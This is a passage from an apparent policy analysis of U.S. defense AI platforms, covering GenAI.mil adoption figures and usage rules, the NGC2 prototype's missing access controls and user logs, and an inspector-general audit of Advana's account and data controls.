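Most of the published user numbers are running totals of everyone who has used the platform. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a Pentagon official counted 1.1 million "unique users" in February 2026 and that another counted 1.2 million "discrete users" in April. In June, Undersecretary Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quoted the remark but reported the figure as a count of users, not daily users. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, also gave a total, writing that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform in its first six months.

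The number of prompts shows that the daily figure was wrong. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts since launch, or about 44 each. If the 1.1 million people who had joined by early February had each sent one prompt per working day, they alone would have sent about 80 million by late May. The number of daily users must have been much lower, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

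Michael's starting point of 80,000 AI users in December is also doubtful, because NIPRGPT had reached 700,000 people by the time it closed. Some of the growth came from people switching from one chatbot to another.

Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users in total at the start of July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the department gave the same number two months later. Either growth had stalled or someone reused an old figure. In late September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly count higher than the total from the start of the month. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could explain part of this jump, but an official may have given a total as if it were a weekly figure.

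### The Marine Corps rules of January 2026

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a force-wide message numbered MARADMIN 018/26, sets fairly typical rules. All Marines, civilians and contractors may use GenAI.mil on government equipment. They may enter controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that the government restricts but does not classify), but not personally identifiable information, protected health information or anything classified. Commands that want a separate AI tool need approval from the deputy commandant for information, but Marines may keep using other authorized systems such as CamoGPT.

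The ban on personal information is probably the hardest rule to follow. Service members quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* were using the platform for awards packages and performance reviews, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that ChatGPT could help with travel forms. These documents normally identify someone. Much personal information also counts as controlled unclassified information, so a Marine could easily think the permission covers it. An example of how to remove names and identity numbers from a file before uploading it would help, but the message does not include one.

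Users must evaluate and verify GenAI.mil's output before using it for official purposes, and they are accountable for any product they derive from it. This rule is clear and perhaps the only workable one for emails and memos. It is harder to apply when a lance corporal's draft passes through three offices, because each person who signs it may assume that the previous one checked the facts.

The message does not explain what happens after a violation. It refers readers to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which announces the U.S. Marine Corps' *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the 2024 guidance, the Corps handles misuse of government software through existing policy. The guidance cites two documents for that policy: a Navy memo that its reference list marks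 as superseded, and a 2022 Pentagon strategy on responsible AI, which is unlikely to specify penalties.

Copying probably explains this. The Marine guidance repeats much of the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) almost word for word. It uses the same two reference letters, but in the Army's list they stand for different documents, a NIST framework for managing AI risk and a toolkit for responsible AI. A soldier looking there for the consequences of misuse would not find them either. A commander would presumably turn to the ordinary rules on computer misuse and on handling sensitive information. Breaking those rules can carry serious penalties, and users ought to know which rules apply to pasting a roster into a chatbot.

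### How the Army's rules differ

Because of the shared text, the two services agree on most points. Both tell users to expect no privacy in their prompts, to "distrust and verify" the output and to label documents they made with AI. Both discourage commands from banning the tools. The Army adds that users are not inherently responsible for what the tool produces, but are responsible for the products and decisions they make with it. A soldier would therefore be at fault for putting a false figure in a briefing, but not for the tool having produced it.

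The Army also has record-keeping requirements that the Marine message lacks. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) requires owners of AI systems to capture prompts and outputs, determine which are official records, and be able to produce those records under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government documents. But the memo applies to Army organizations, and CDAO runs GenAI.mil. When soldiers moved to GenAI.mil, the duty to keep their prompts may have stayed with Army system owners who do not control the platform.

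### Training on offer and training required

The Pentagon offers free GenAI.mil training to its whole workforce but does not appear to require it. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that it had live and on-demand sessions for each of the three models in September 2026. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waitlist, DefenseScoop reported. That is about one in 30 of the users he counted, although the 50,000 may not include people who took a course from their own service or read the self-help pages.

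The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), issued in May, requires every active and reserve Marine to complete a one-time online course of about 45 minutes by December 31, 2026. The Corps encourages its civilian staff to take the course but does not require it. The course covers basic concepts, practical uses and ways AI can support decisions. It aims for awareness more than technical skill, and the Corps wants Marines to finish with an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting in a risk-informed way. The published description does not mention checking AI output, for example for invented citations, though a course with these aims could still teach it.

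Users can log in without completing the course. Marines had access from December 2025 and could use the platform for a year before taking the course. Those who take it on a personal device may do the practical exercise with commercial chatbots, because GenAI.mil needs a computer that accepts the identity card. This makes the course easier to finish, but it gives people practice with the tools the military wants them to stop using for work.

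The Army relies mainly on its older courses. Its 2025 records memo lists annual training in subjects such as information security and records management, and requires personnel to develop awareness of responsible AI use. In February 2026, the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026) changed how often soldiers take two of the most relevant courses, citing an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to reduce mandatory training. If soldiers now take them less often, the Army has cut back training on protecting data soon after giving everyone an AI tool into which they can enter it.

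### An order to use it every day

Hegseth told the department's workforce to log in to GenAI.mil, learn the tool and build it into their work immediately. He wrote that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". A Navy spokesperson later called GenAI.mil the mandated platform for the department's users.

The launch confused some of its intended users. A pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether hackers had sent it. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said the tool had arrived without any training, and decided not to use it until someone specified which tasks it was for. An infantry corporal was much happier with the tool, which he had used to write standard operating procedures for his company. It had covered points he had not considered, and his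 superiors praised the result, but he warned that people must check its facts.

These accounts come from a few mostly anonymous people in the first days after the launch, so they do not show how common the confusion was. Some of the gaps have since closed. The Marine message came six weeks later, and Michael said in June that the policies were clear. He compared GenAI.mil to a web browser, which also has rules and can also be misused. The comparison works better for misuse than for mistakes, because someone who finds a number on a website can usually see who published it, while a number from a chatbot can go into a memo without any visible source.

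Gemini on GenAI.mil drew on web content by default, which the Department of War promoted at launch as a way to reduce made-up answers. A defense official told DefenseScoop that this was "catastrophic for accuracy" and that the average user would not know how to turn it off. Searching the web probably does reduce made-up answers, but it can also bring in outdated or mistaken pages. An officer drafting an order needs the current manual, and a popular summary of last year's edition could be worse than no answer. Two minutes of instruction on this setting would deal with much of the problem.

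### Open access and unchecked text

A strong reason to keep access open is that people will use chatbots whether or not the military provides one. Some of the troops who spoke to DefenseScoop had previously used only public versions for their administrative work. Chiulli, explaining why the Army had blocked NIPRGPT instead of just issuing guidance, said soldiers will use whatever is useful "as long as they can get to the website". Without an approved tool, some soldiers would turn to their phones, where the military cannot see what they enter. Nobody appears to have measured how far the use of public chatbots fell after December 2025, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

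Open access also gives people practice. They can learn where a model fails by using it for routine memos, where mistakes do fairly little harm. Air Education and Training Command described the Air Force's earlier platform as a testing ground that yielded data on how people use AI and helped design training for particular roles.

The case for restricting access depends on how the text will be used. A reservist who used GenAI.mil to help write 60-day training plans found that they lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", which a less experienced person might have missed. Michael described a staff member loading source papers into the tool and getting a draft report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) includes the same example. The time saving may be real, but as with Maven's one-page reports,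 someone who has not read the source papers would struggle to notice an omitted program or an invented cost. Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so an error could end up in a budget.

The department could leave access open and require a second person to trace the factual claims in certain documents, such as range risk assessments, operations orders and reports to Congress, back to their sources. These checks would do more than restricting logins, which would deprive people of practice with the tool and still leave them free to write bad documents with public ones. Reviewers could see which drafts involved AI from the labels that the Army and the Marine Corps already ask for, provided people add them.

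Open access will be harder to defend if the platform expands as planned. Stanley, the head of CDAO, said in June 2026 that the department was looking at higher classification levels for GenAI.mil (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Marine Corps also expects the platform to connect to Marine Corps data sources. A chatbot that searched classified files for anyone with an identity card would break the need-to-know rule, so GenAI.mil would have to check each user's permissions before answering.

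### Prompt logs and the lack of a public audit

GenAI.mil stores users' chat histories, and officials can count the prompts. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published who may read the chats, how long it keeps them or whether anyone reviews a sample. Service members were asking about these rules within days of the launch. The Air Force had answered part of the question for NIPRGPT by telling users that it logged and audited all interactions and that the government could inspect anything stored on the system. The General Services Administration has published more detail about USAi, its chatbot for other federal agencies. Each agency's administrator can see that agency's logs for a limited period before the system deletes them, and the agency may use the logs for audits and oversight. The Pentagon could probably publish similar details about GenAI.mil without exposing anything sensitive.

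Federal law also requires agencies to preserve some of this material. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers prompts, outputs and audit trails. For example, an agency may require staff to keep the prompts they used to search for documents under a Freedom of Information Act request, as evidence of how they searched. The Air Force set a poor precedent for preservation when it closed NIPRGPT in December 2025. Users had three weeks' notice and no export tool, and the memo to staff did not make clear what would happen to the stored data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

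As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public audit of GenAI.mil, no documented incident and no measured rate of misuse. The closest thing to an audit is a follow-up evaluation of earlier recommendations about AI, which the DoW Office of Inspector General opened on June 29 (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that people follow the rules, because a data spill on GenAI.mil might never become public if CDAO treats the details of incident response as controlled information, as the Air Force did for NIPRGPT.

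The department could get a rough measure of misuse with little effort by reviewing a random sample of prompts. If reviewers found banned personal information in 10 of 1,000 prompts, the rate would be about 1 percent, or some 570,000 violations among the 57 million prompts that officials had counted by May. Measuring mistakes would take longer, because someone has to compare each finished document with its sources, but a few hundred documents would give a reasonable idea of how often people check what they send.

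## The Army's NGC2 prototype: a battlefield system without user logs

In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer found that the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) kept no record of what its users did, whereas GenAI.mil keeps its users' chats. NGC2 is a new battlefield system meant to replace the separate systems that Army units use to manage artillery, supplies and airspace. It brings their data together so that soldiers can reach it from a tablet and AI tools can sort and analyze it. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: communications links, computing infrastructure, a shared data layer, and the applications that people use.

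In July 2025, the Army awarded $99.6 million to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to build an NGC2 prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado within 11 months. The team included Palantir and Microsoft.

### The memo of September 5, 2025

The memo came from Chiulli, who had blocked NIPRGPT from Army networks that April and who was also the authorizing official for the NGC2 prototype. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", he wrote, according to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. He reported three failures of governance:

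- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties.
- No log tracked what users did.
- Applications from outside companies ran on the platform without an Army security assessment.

The first two failures make each other worse. A unit can reasonably give many people access to its data if it logs who views what, and it can tolerate gaps in those logs if each person can reach only a small part of the data. The prototype, as Chiulli described it, had neither safeguard. If a target list had leaked, the Army would have had to suspect every user, with no record to rule anyone out.

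Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as very high risk. He also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" in the memo, which Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. This criticism concerns how the Army and its contractors were working, so fixing the software alone would not address it.

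### Replies from Anduril, Palantir and the Army

Anduril said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of the "normal process" of development and that the memo "reflects an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program".

Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." According to GuruFocus' *Palantir falls on Army memo flagging security risks in battlefield system*, the company also said that its software already had security authorizations for sensitive and classified data, that the developers had mitigated the findings from testing before anyone used the system in the field, and that the first division-level event had gone ahead without delay.

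Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, first responded in a written statement, quoted in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025). He said the review had helped the program office and the vendor in "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and putting mitigations in place. On October 3 he told Reuters that many of the issues had taken only weeks or days to fix, and that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities.

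These replies are compatible with the memo but leave much of it unanswered. Palantir was defending its own product, but Chiulli was writing about the whole platform, including other companies' applications. Garciga's remark about the last application concerns software flaws and does not establish whether a supply clerk could still open the target list, or whether anyone would know if the clerk did. Anduril's reply was the broadest, but it gave no detail an outsider could check. Collins's headline also went further than Garciga's statement, since a fault can be mitigated by temporarily limiting who uses a system, without being fixed.

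The Army can fairly say that this was an early prototype and that an authorizing official's job is to review a system bluntly at that stage. Garciga made a similar point, saying that the Army has to build in cybersecurity early and that he thought it had done so, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. But the public learned of the review only because someone leaked it, and the Army has not released a follow-up.

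### From two divisions to I Corps

The first large test, Ivy Sting, began on September 15, ten days after the memo. The 4th Infantry Division then repeated the exercise about once a month until March 2026, adding units and functions. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested a second prototype, from a team led by Lockheed Martin, in a series called Lightning Surge. In May its soldiers linked sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines. The same month, the 4th Division ran the system across its training areas in Colorado under simulated cyber and electronic attacks.

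On June 22 the Army chose a common data baseline, a single version of the data layer for both divisions to build on. Anduril leads the work, with Palantir and Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The announcement does not mention access rules or logs, but a shared data layer could help with both. If each division had its own, the Army would have to write its access rules twice and combine two sets of logs to follow one person's actions.

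The prototype phase ended in July with a 10-day exercise involving about 10,000 people at Fort Irwin, California. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Division, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). The Army declared the system ready to expand. On September 30 it gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to keep developing the data layer, and in October it hired nine companies to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

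I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Indo-Pacific, is next to receive the system. Its commander wants it throughout the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 but said the pace depends on resources, according to Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Access settings are much easier to correct in two divisions than in 11, because every new unit builds habits and applications around the settings it receives.

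### Whether anyone confirmed the fixes

During the July 2026 exercise, Army officials described NGC2's security to reporters at Fort Irwin. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernization of command systems, said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If the Army follows this process in practice, that addresses the finding about unassessed applications. Another officer said that monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly during a test and had isolated it automatically. The Army can therefore monitor the software to some extent, but none of the officials Axios quoted mentioned logging users' actions or limiting what each user can open.

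Outside scrutiny has focused on other matters. The final version of the 2026 defense bill held back half of NGC2's funding until the Army gave Congress more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. The Government Accountability Office's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined user needs, schedule and cost. It also summarized an evaluation that the Army's test command wrote after an exercise in January and February 2026. The evaluators praised progress in all four layers and listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for later tests, so some security testing still had to be done about five months after the memo.

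No public audit, test report or later memo appears to confirm that NGC2 now limits access by duty and logs what users do. The Army has probably done at least part of this, since both features are common in business software and the authorizing official who wrote such a harsh memo had good reason to insist on them. But the only evidence is general assurances from the companies and officials responsible for the system. Chiulli became the Army's acting chief information officer after Garciga retired in 2026, so he could settle the question with a brief statement, and confirming that the logs exist would help an adversary very little.

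### Access by role and by attribute

dev.ua's summary describes the memo's first finding as a lack of role-based access control. The Pentagon's "zero trust" policy requires this control because it assumes an intruder may already be inside the network, so a valid login should not give access to everything.

Suppose a sergeant named Novak is an intelligence analyst in an armored brigade, where she watches drone video and proposes targets. In June she moves to the division's supply section to plan fuel deliveries.

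With role-based access, an administrator gives Novak's account the role "brigade intelligence analyst", which lets her watch the video and read and add to the target list. When she changes jobs, the administrator has to remove that role and assign "division supply planner". Administrators usually remember to add the new role because the user can't work without it, but they may forget to remove the old one because nobody complains if it stays. After three job changes, Novak might hold four sets of permissions and need only one, so organizations also review accounts periodically.

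Attribute-based access depends on facts about the user and the file instead of assigned roles. Each time Novak tries to open a file, the software compares her unit, duty and clearance with the file's labels for classification, owner and purpose. It may also check the device and network she is using. A rule might let intelligence staff open video that belongs to their own brigade. Once the personnel system records her transfer, her next attempt to open the video fails without anyone having to edit her account. In the prototype as Chiulli described it, she could have opened everything both before and after the transfer.

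The attribute method depends on accurate facts. If the personnel office enters Novak's move two weeks late, she keeps access to the video for those two weeks and can't see the fuel plans she now needs. Someone must also label the data, and the Army has a great deal of it. In October 2025 Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, was still asking, "How do we get attribute-based access control?", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Chiulli told a conference in August 2026 that the Army has hundreds, maybe thousands, of systems and still had to work out how to tag their data, according to AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*.

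Controlling access is harder on a battlefield than in an office. An enemy can jam or cut a unit's connection, a problem an Army official raised in a Federal News Network article (2025) sponsored by the identity-software company Okta. A tablet that cannot reach the central identity service has to rely on a stored copy of the access rules, which may be out of date. People also take over each other's jobs without warning. If the brigade's intelligence officer is wounded, a lieutenant may need the target list within a minute, and people could die if the system denies access.

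Hospitals face a similar problem with patient records, and many allow emergency access, in which a doctor can override the block, the software records the override, and someone reviews it afterwards. The same arrangement would suit a brigade, but only if its software recorded overrides properly.

The Pentagon is also automating how people request access. DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026) promises access within hours, instant removal when a person departs, and a permanent record of every access event. This would clearly improve on the paper form it replaces. A reviewer could use the record to establish when Novak gained and lost the right to open the target list, but it would not necessarily cover what she did with the list in between.

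### What a standard audit log records

The NIST catalog's control for this, Content of Audit Records (AU-3), requires each entry to establish the event's type, time, location, source and outcome, and the people or objects involved. An entry for Novak might read: May 12, 14:02:11, workstation 7, account NOVAK, accepted proposed target T-114, saved.

An entry like this is useful for the usual security checks. Investigators can see who opened a target list that leaked, and a reviewer who sees that an account was active at 3 a.m. while its owner was on leave can ask why.

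Even this basic log depends on each person using their own login. Ellis told reporters that an earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, with combat gloves on and in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that a soldier logs in once. The change was sensible and probably removed a strong temptation to share passwords. But if a crew passes an unlocked tablet around a vehicle, the log will attribute everyone's actions to whoever logged in.

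NGC2 combined more than 40 applications by August 2026. If each has a separate log, with its own clock and its own names for users and targets, someone tracing one decision may have to match entries across several logs by hand.

### A decision record for one target

Suppose T-114 was the pipe truck and the strike went ahead. The standard entry shows that Novak accepted the target, but a reviewer would also need to know what she saw and what she did with it to decide whether she was careless, badly trained or misled by the software.

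The record below is constructed. It does not come from NGC2 or any other real system.

| Item | Constructed entry | In a standard log? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, time and place | Sgt. Novak, May 12, 14:02:11, workstation 7 | Yes |
| Action | Accepted proposed target T-114 | Yes |
| What the system displayed | Label "missile launcher", score 0.81; link to the original video | Usually not |
| Model version | Vehicle detector 4.2, installed May 9 | Usually not |
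| Age of the data | Video 6 minutes old; list of civilian sites 41 days old | Usually not |
| Time spent | 9 seconds from display to acceptance; video not opened | Only if the software logs both events |
| Changes made | Moved the aim point 12 meters; left the label as it was | Often only that an edit occurred |
| Reason given | "Same type as yesterday's launcher" | No |
| Approval | Maj. Lind, 14:06:40, from a one-page summary without the video | Name and time only |

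With the full record, the reviewer can see that neither Novak nor Lind watched the video and that the model was three days old. If analysts in other brigades also began accepting the same wrong label after May 9, the new model is the likely cause. If only Novak accepted it, the reviewer should look at her training and workload. The list of civilian sites was 41 days old, which is a separate problem that neither of them could have solved by examining the truck more closely.

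A single short time in the log is weak evidence of a hasty check. Novak's entry shows nine seconds, but Novak may have watched the same truck on another screen for an hour. A median of nine seconds across 2,000 acceptances, with the video opened in 3 percent of them, would be good evidence that checking had become a formality. If commanders punished short times, though, analysts would learn to leave the window open while they did something else.

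A system should keep the same record when someone rejects a proposal, because otherwise nobody could detect algorithm aversion. Errors of omission, such as missing a launcher that the model never flagged, would still leave no entry. To find them, the unit would have to save a sample of the original video and have people search it later.

The logs would need fairly little storage. A text record like this one takes up perhaps 2 kilobytes, so 5,000 decisions a day would need about 10 megabytes. Adding a 500-kilobyte image of the screen to each record would raise that to 2.5 gigabytes, which is easy to store in a data center but hard to send over a jammed radio link. A tablet could send the text at once and hold the images until it has a better connection, but a unit that lost the tablet before sending them would lose the images too. The Army could also save space by storing only the model version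 and the exact data used, and recreating the screen when needed. That works only if the old models and data remain available, and companies that update their software every few weeks may not keep them unless the contract requires it.

Decision records are also sensitive, because an enemy who captured a month of them would learn what the Army can see and which targets it missed. They therefore need tighter access rules than the target list.

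## Advana: what an inspector general found about access

The Army has offered only general assurances that it fixed NGC2's access controls, but there is a public, independent audit with counts for Advana, the data platform that CDAO runs for the whole department. The Department of War's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, released *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (DOWIG-2026-079) on May 7, 2026. According to the audit, Advana collects data from 437 source systems in at least 55 organizations and converts it to a common format so that users can search and analyze it, in some cases with AI.

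The Pentagon's comptroller launched Advana (short for "advancing analytics") in 2021 to track purchases. It had some 20,000 users within months and more than 72,000 by 2023, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). By then people also used it for logistics and readiness. A mistake in Advana would usually take longer to cause harm than a wrong box in Maven. For example, a planner who trusts a wrong count of artillery shells might send the next shipment to the wrong depot.

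### Twenty controls and three systems

The auditors worked from July 2024 to November 2025. They examined interface controls, the automated and manual steps that ensure data moves between systems accurately, completely and on time. They excluded 50 financial systems because accounting firms audit those every year, so 387 systems remained.

The auditors tested 20 controls from the NIST catalog. Sixteen applied in the same way across the whole platform. For the other four, the auditors examined three source systems: the Safety-Integrated Risk Information System; Hypori Halo, which gives people access to military apps from their own phones; and the Global Decision Support System, which the Air Force uses to manage airlift. They chose these systems based on factors such as the number of records and how often people used the data, so the three cannot represent the other 384.

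Fifteen of the 20 controls were effective. Ten of the 20 only require an organization to have a policy and procedures on some subject, and CDAO passed all of these. It failed five of the other 10: managing accounts, making agreements between systems, validating incoming data, handling errors, and handling and retaining information. The office was better at writing rules than at carrying them out. The only control from the audit-log family was one of the policy controls, so the result doesn't show what Advana's logs record.

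### The request forms of 29 privileged users

CDAO identified 29 privileged users who could change interface settings or affect how data moved between Advana and its sources. Each needed an approved access request form. On this form, the applicant explains why the job requires access, a supervisor confirms the need-to-know, and a security manager and the owner of the information also sign. CDAO's policy required its staff to check the form before granting access.

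The auditors obtained the 29 forms in April 2025 and found that 26 did not support privileged access. Some had more than one problem.

| Problem | Number of forms |
| --- | --- |
| No signature from the supervisor, security manager or information owner | 23 |
| Contractor's access date had passed | 14 |
| Form supported only ordinary access | 5 |
| Supervisor had not confirmed the need-to-know | 1 |

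The five forms for ordinary access are probably the most worrying, because those users had received more access than their forms requested. The 14 expired forms are harder to judge, because the auditors did not check whether the contractors had received extensions and acknowledged that some may still have needed access. One contractor's form had expired in May 2019, almost six years before the auditors saw it. The auditors reported no case in which a privileged user misused an account or altered data.

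CDAO replied that the forms were four years old and did not reflect its current process, which it had since automated. This is a reasonable defense of how it handles new requests, but the 29 people still had privileged access in 2025 based on the old forms. At least one form was presumably more than four years old, since its access date ended in 2019.

The office also said it reviewed privileged users monthly and annually. The auditors replied that 26 of the 29 forms were inadequate. Both statements could be true if the reviewers asked whether each person still needed the role but never opened the form. One person could have corrected most of the forms in a few weeks.

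### The gap in the 180-day rule

Ordinary users far outnumber privileged ones. The policy in force during the audit provided two ways to close ordinary users' accounts: the software deactivated an account after more than 180 days without a login, or CDAO closed it at the request of the user or a supervisor. The policy did not include periodic reviews of whether ordinary users still needed access.

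Suppose a captain in a logistics office has an account that lets her see ammunition stocks, and in June she moves to a recruiting post. Her old supervisor forgets to report the move, and her new one doesn't know the account exists. If she never logs in again, the account closes after 180 days. But if she logs in once in October, the 180 days start over, and two or three logins a year would keep the account open indefinitely.

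The 180-day rule is still useful, because an intruder could take over a forgotten account without its owner noticing. But it applies only to accounts that people have stopped using, so it never affects someone who keeps looking at the data after losing their need-to-know.

A periodic account review would catch the captain. At a set interval, the account manager emails each supervisor a list of the accounts their people hold. The supervisor confirms each account, reduces its permissions or removes it, and the software suspends any account the supervisor doesn't respond about. Otherwise, accounts would stay open whenever a supervisor ignored the email. At two minutes an account, reviewing 72,000 accounts would take 2,400 hours, an average of about 44 hours for each of 55 organizations.

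A supervisor with 200 names to review could easily approve them all without checking. A list that put recent transfers at the top and showed which data each person had opened would make this less likely. CDAO agreed to add reviews of ordinary accounts and said it had already updated its policy. The auditors accepted this response but kept the recommendation open until they could verify the updated policy.

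CDAO also pointed out that a login to Advana does not open all the data in it. The platform has more than 2,000 categories of data, and users have to request access to each one. Data stewards, who oversee their organization's data on the platform, may review these requests. The Advana team and the owners of each category then review access twice a year. The auditors rated the control that limits people to the information they need as effective. The captain might therefore still be able to log in but no longer open the ammunition data. That depends on the steward learning that she had moved, and the steward may work in a different organization.

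### More than 10,000 people who can manage interfaces

CDAO objected to the idea that everyone who manages an interface is a privileged user. It said people build most of Advana's connections by writing Python code, which is ordinary work for a developer. It put the number of people who can manage interfaces in the low 10,000s, compared with the dozen or so it thought NIST had in mind. It said there was a practical limit to reviewing so many users.

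The auditors answered that they had never asked for a review of all 10,000 builders. Their recommendation covered only the 29 people who could perform security functions that ordinary builders could not. They were right about that, but the number of builders raises a separate concern. A builder who writes a filter that accidentally drops damaged vehicles could make a brigade look ready for war when it is not, and the dashboard would show that wrong information to everyone who used it. Access forms would do little to prevent this. Having a second person read the code for the most widely used dashboards would help more, and it would not require CDAO to review every builder.

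Officials also blamed staff shortages and turnover for the missing agreements and poor account management. Defense One reported that CDAO lost nearly 60 percent of its workers after the administration began cutting staff in February 2025. The cuts can explain slow repairs but not all the original failures. The auditors' list of source systems dated from June 2024, so all 78 systems without an agreement were connected before the cuts. Earlier turnover and the rapid growth in users may have contributed to those failures.

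Besides citing staffing, officials said they did not think the NIST requirements for interfaces applied to a system as large and complicated as Advana. The auditors replied that Pentagon policy makes no exception for size. But they said that if a control cost too much, CDAO could record that it accepted the risk and tell users which controls were missing.

### Connections without an agreement

A data-sharing agreement sets out who is responsible for a connection, how others may use the data and who may see it. CDAO's guidance required one before a system connected, but 78 of the 387 systems, or 20 percent, had none. CDAO signed an agreement for the Air Force's airlift system in October 2024, almost three years after the system connected and three months into the audit, so that system was not among the 78.

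CDAO refused to write the 78 agreements. It planned to cut the number of agreements over two years and keep them only for data with unusual requirements, because the department wants, as far as possible, to share data with "any authorized user for any authorized purpose." The auditors responded that changing the office's guidance would not remove the NIST requirement, and that Advana holds financial, logistical and health data that need different protection.

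CDAO has a point, because staff are more likely to follow one clear default than 387 custom documents. But the default would have to do the same job as the agreements. If a source system changed its format and a readiness dashboard went wrong, people would need to know who had to fix it, and CDAO's reply did not explain how they would know without an agreement.

### Checks on incoming data

The auditors also found that CDAO had platform-wide checks on whether incoming data was accurate and complete for financial systems, but not for non-financial data. Suppose a depot holds 4,800 shells on 100 pallets, and after a software update its system reports pallets instead of shells. Advana would receive "100", which is a valid number. A check for acceptable values could flag the sudden fall, and an automatic message could alert the depot's system owner.

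Users had written their own checks for the three systems the auditors examined. Nobody has published how many of the other 384 systems have any checks. Advana generated error messages, but system owners had to sign up to receive them, and CDAO had not actively told them how. At least one owner received no error messages.

CDAO declined to take responsibility for the checks on incoming data or to send automatic notices to system owners. It said that the people who manage a connection already receive error messages and should write the checks with advice from the data's owners. The auditors insisted that whoever runs a platform must validate the data that enters it. CDAO is right that someone in its office can't know what a plausible number of shells is, but it could still require a check on every connection and let people who do know work out the details.

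The auditors also wanted a banner warning users that data might be inaccurate or incomplete. CDAO refused, though it conceded that every major source system in the department contains such data. A banner on every screen would be of little use because people would soon stop reading it and it would not distinguish good data from bad. To judge how much to trust a dataset, users need details such as when the last update arrived, which checks it passed and which units have not reported.

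The audit cannot show how often Advana gave wrong answers, because the auditors did not test the accuracy of its source data or outputs. Staff for senior leaders also gave them only limited examples of leaders who routinely used non-financial data. The auditors described possible harm, such as a bad decision about munitions, but had not observed any.

### Ten unresolved recommendations

The auditors made 12 recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* reports that CDAO moved under the Pentagon's research and engineering office in August 2025. That office's deputy undersecretary therefore responded for CDAO, agreeing with seven recommendations, at least in principle, and disagreeing with four. The public version of the audit report omits the response to the remaining one.

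The auditors still classed 10 of the 12 as unresolved at publication. CDAO had agreed with five of those but had not, in their view, explained what it would do. For example, CDAO said it already had a process to disable contractors' accounts automatically when their access expired. Given the 14 expired forms, the auditors wanted to know when that process had started. They asked for further comments by June 8, 2026, and neither side appears to have published anything about this since.

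Much of CDAO's answer depended on a new identity management system that the office expected in fiscal 2026. That fiscal year ended in September, and CDAO does not appear to have announced whether Advana uses the system.

### Changes since the audit

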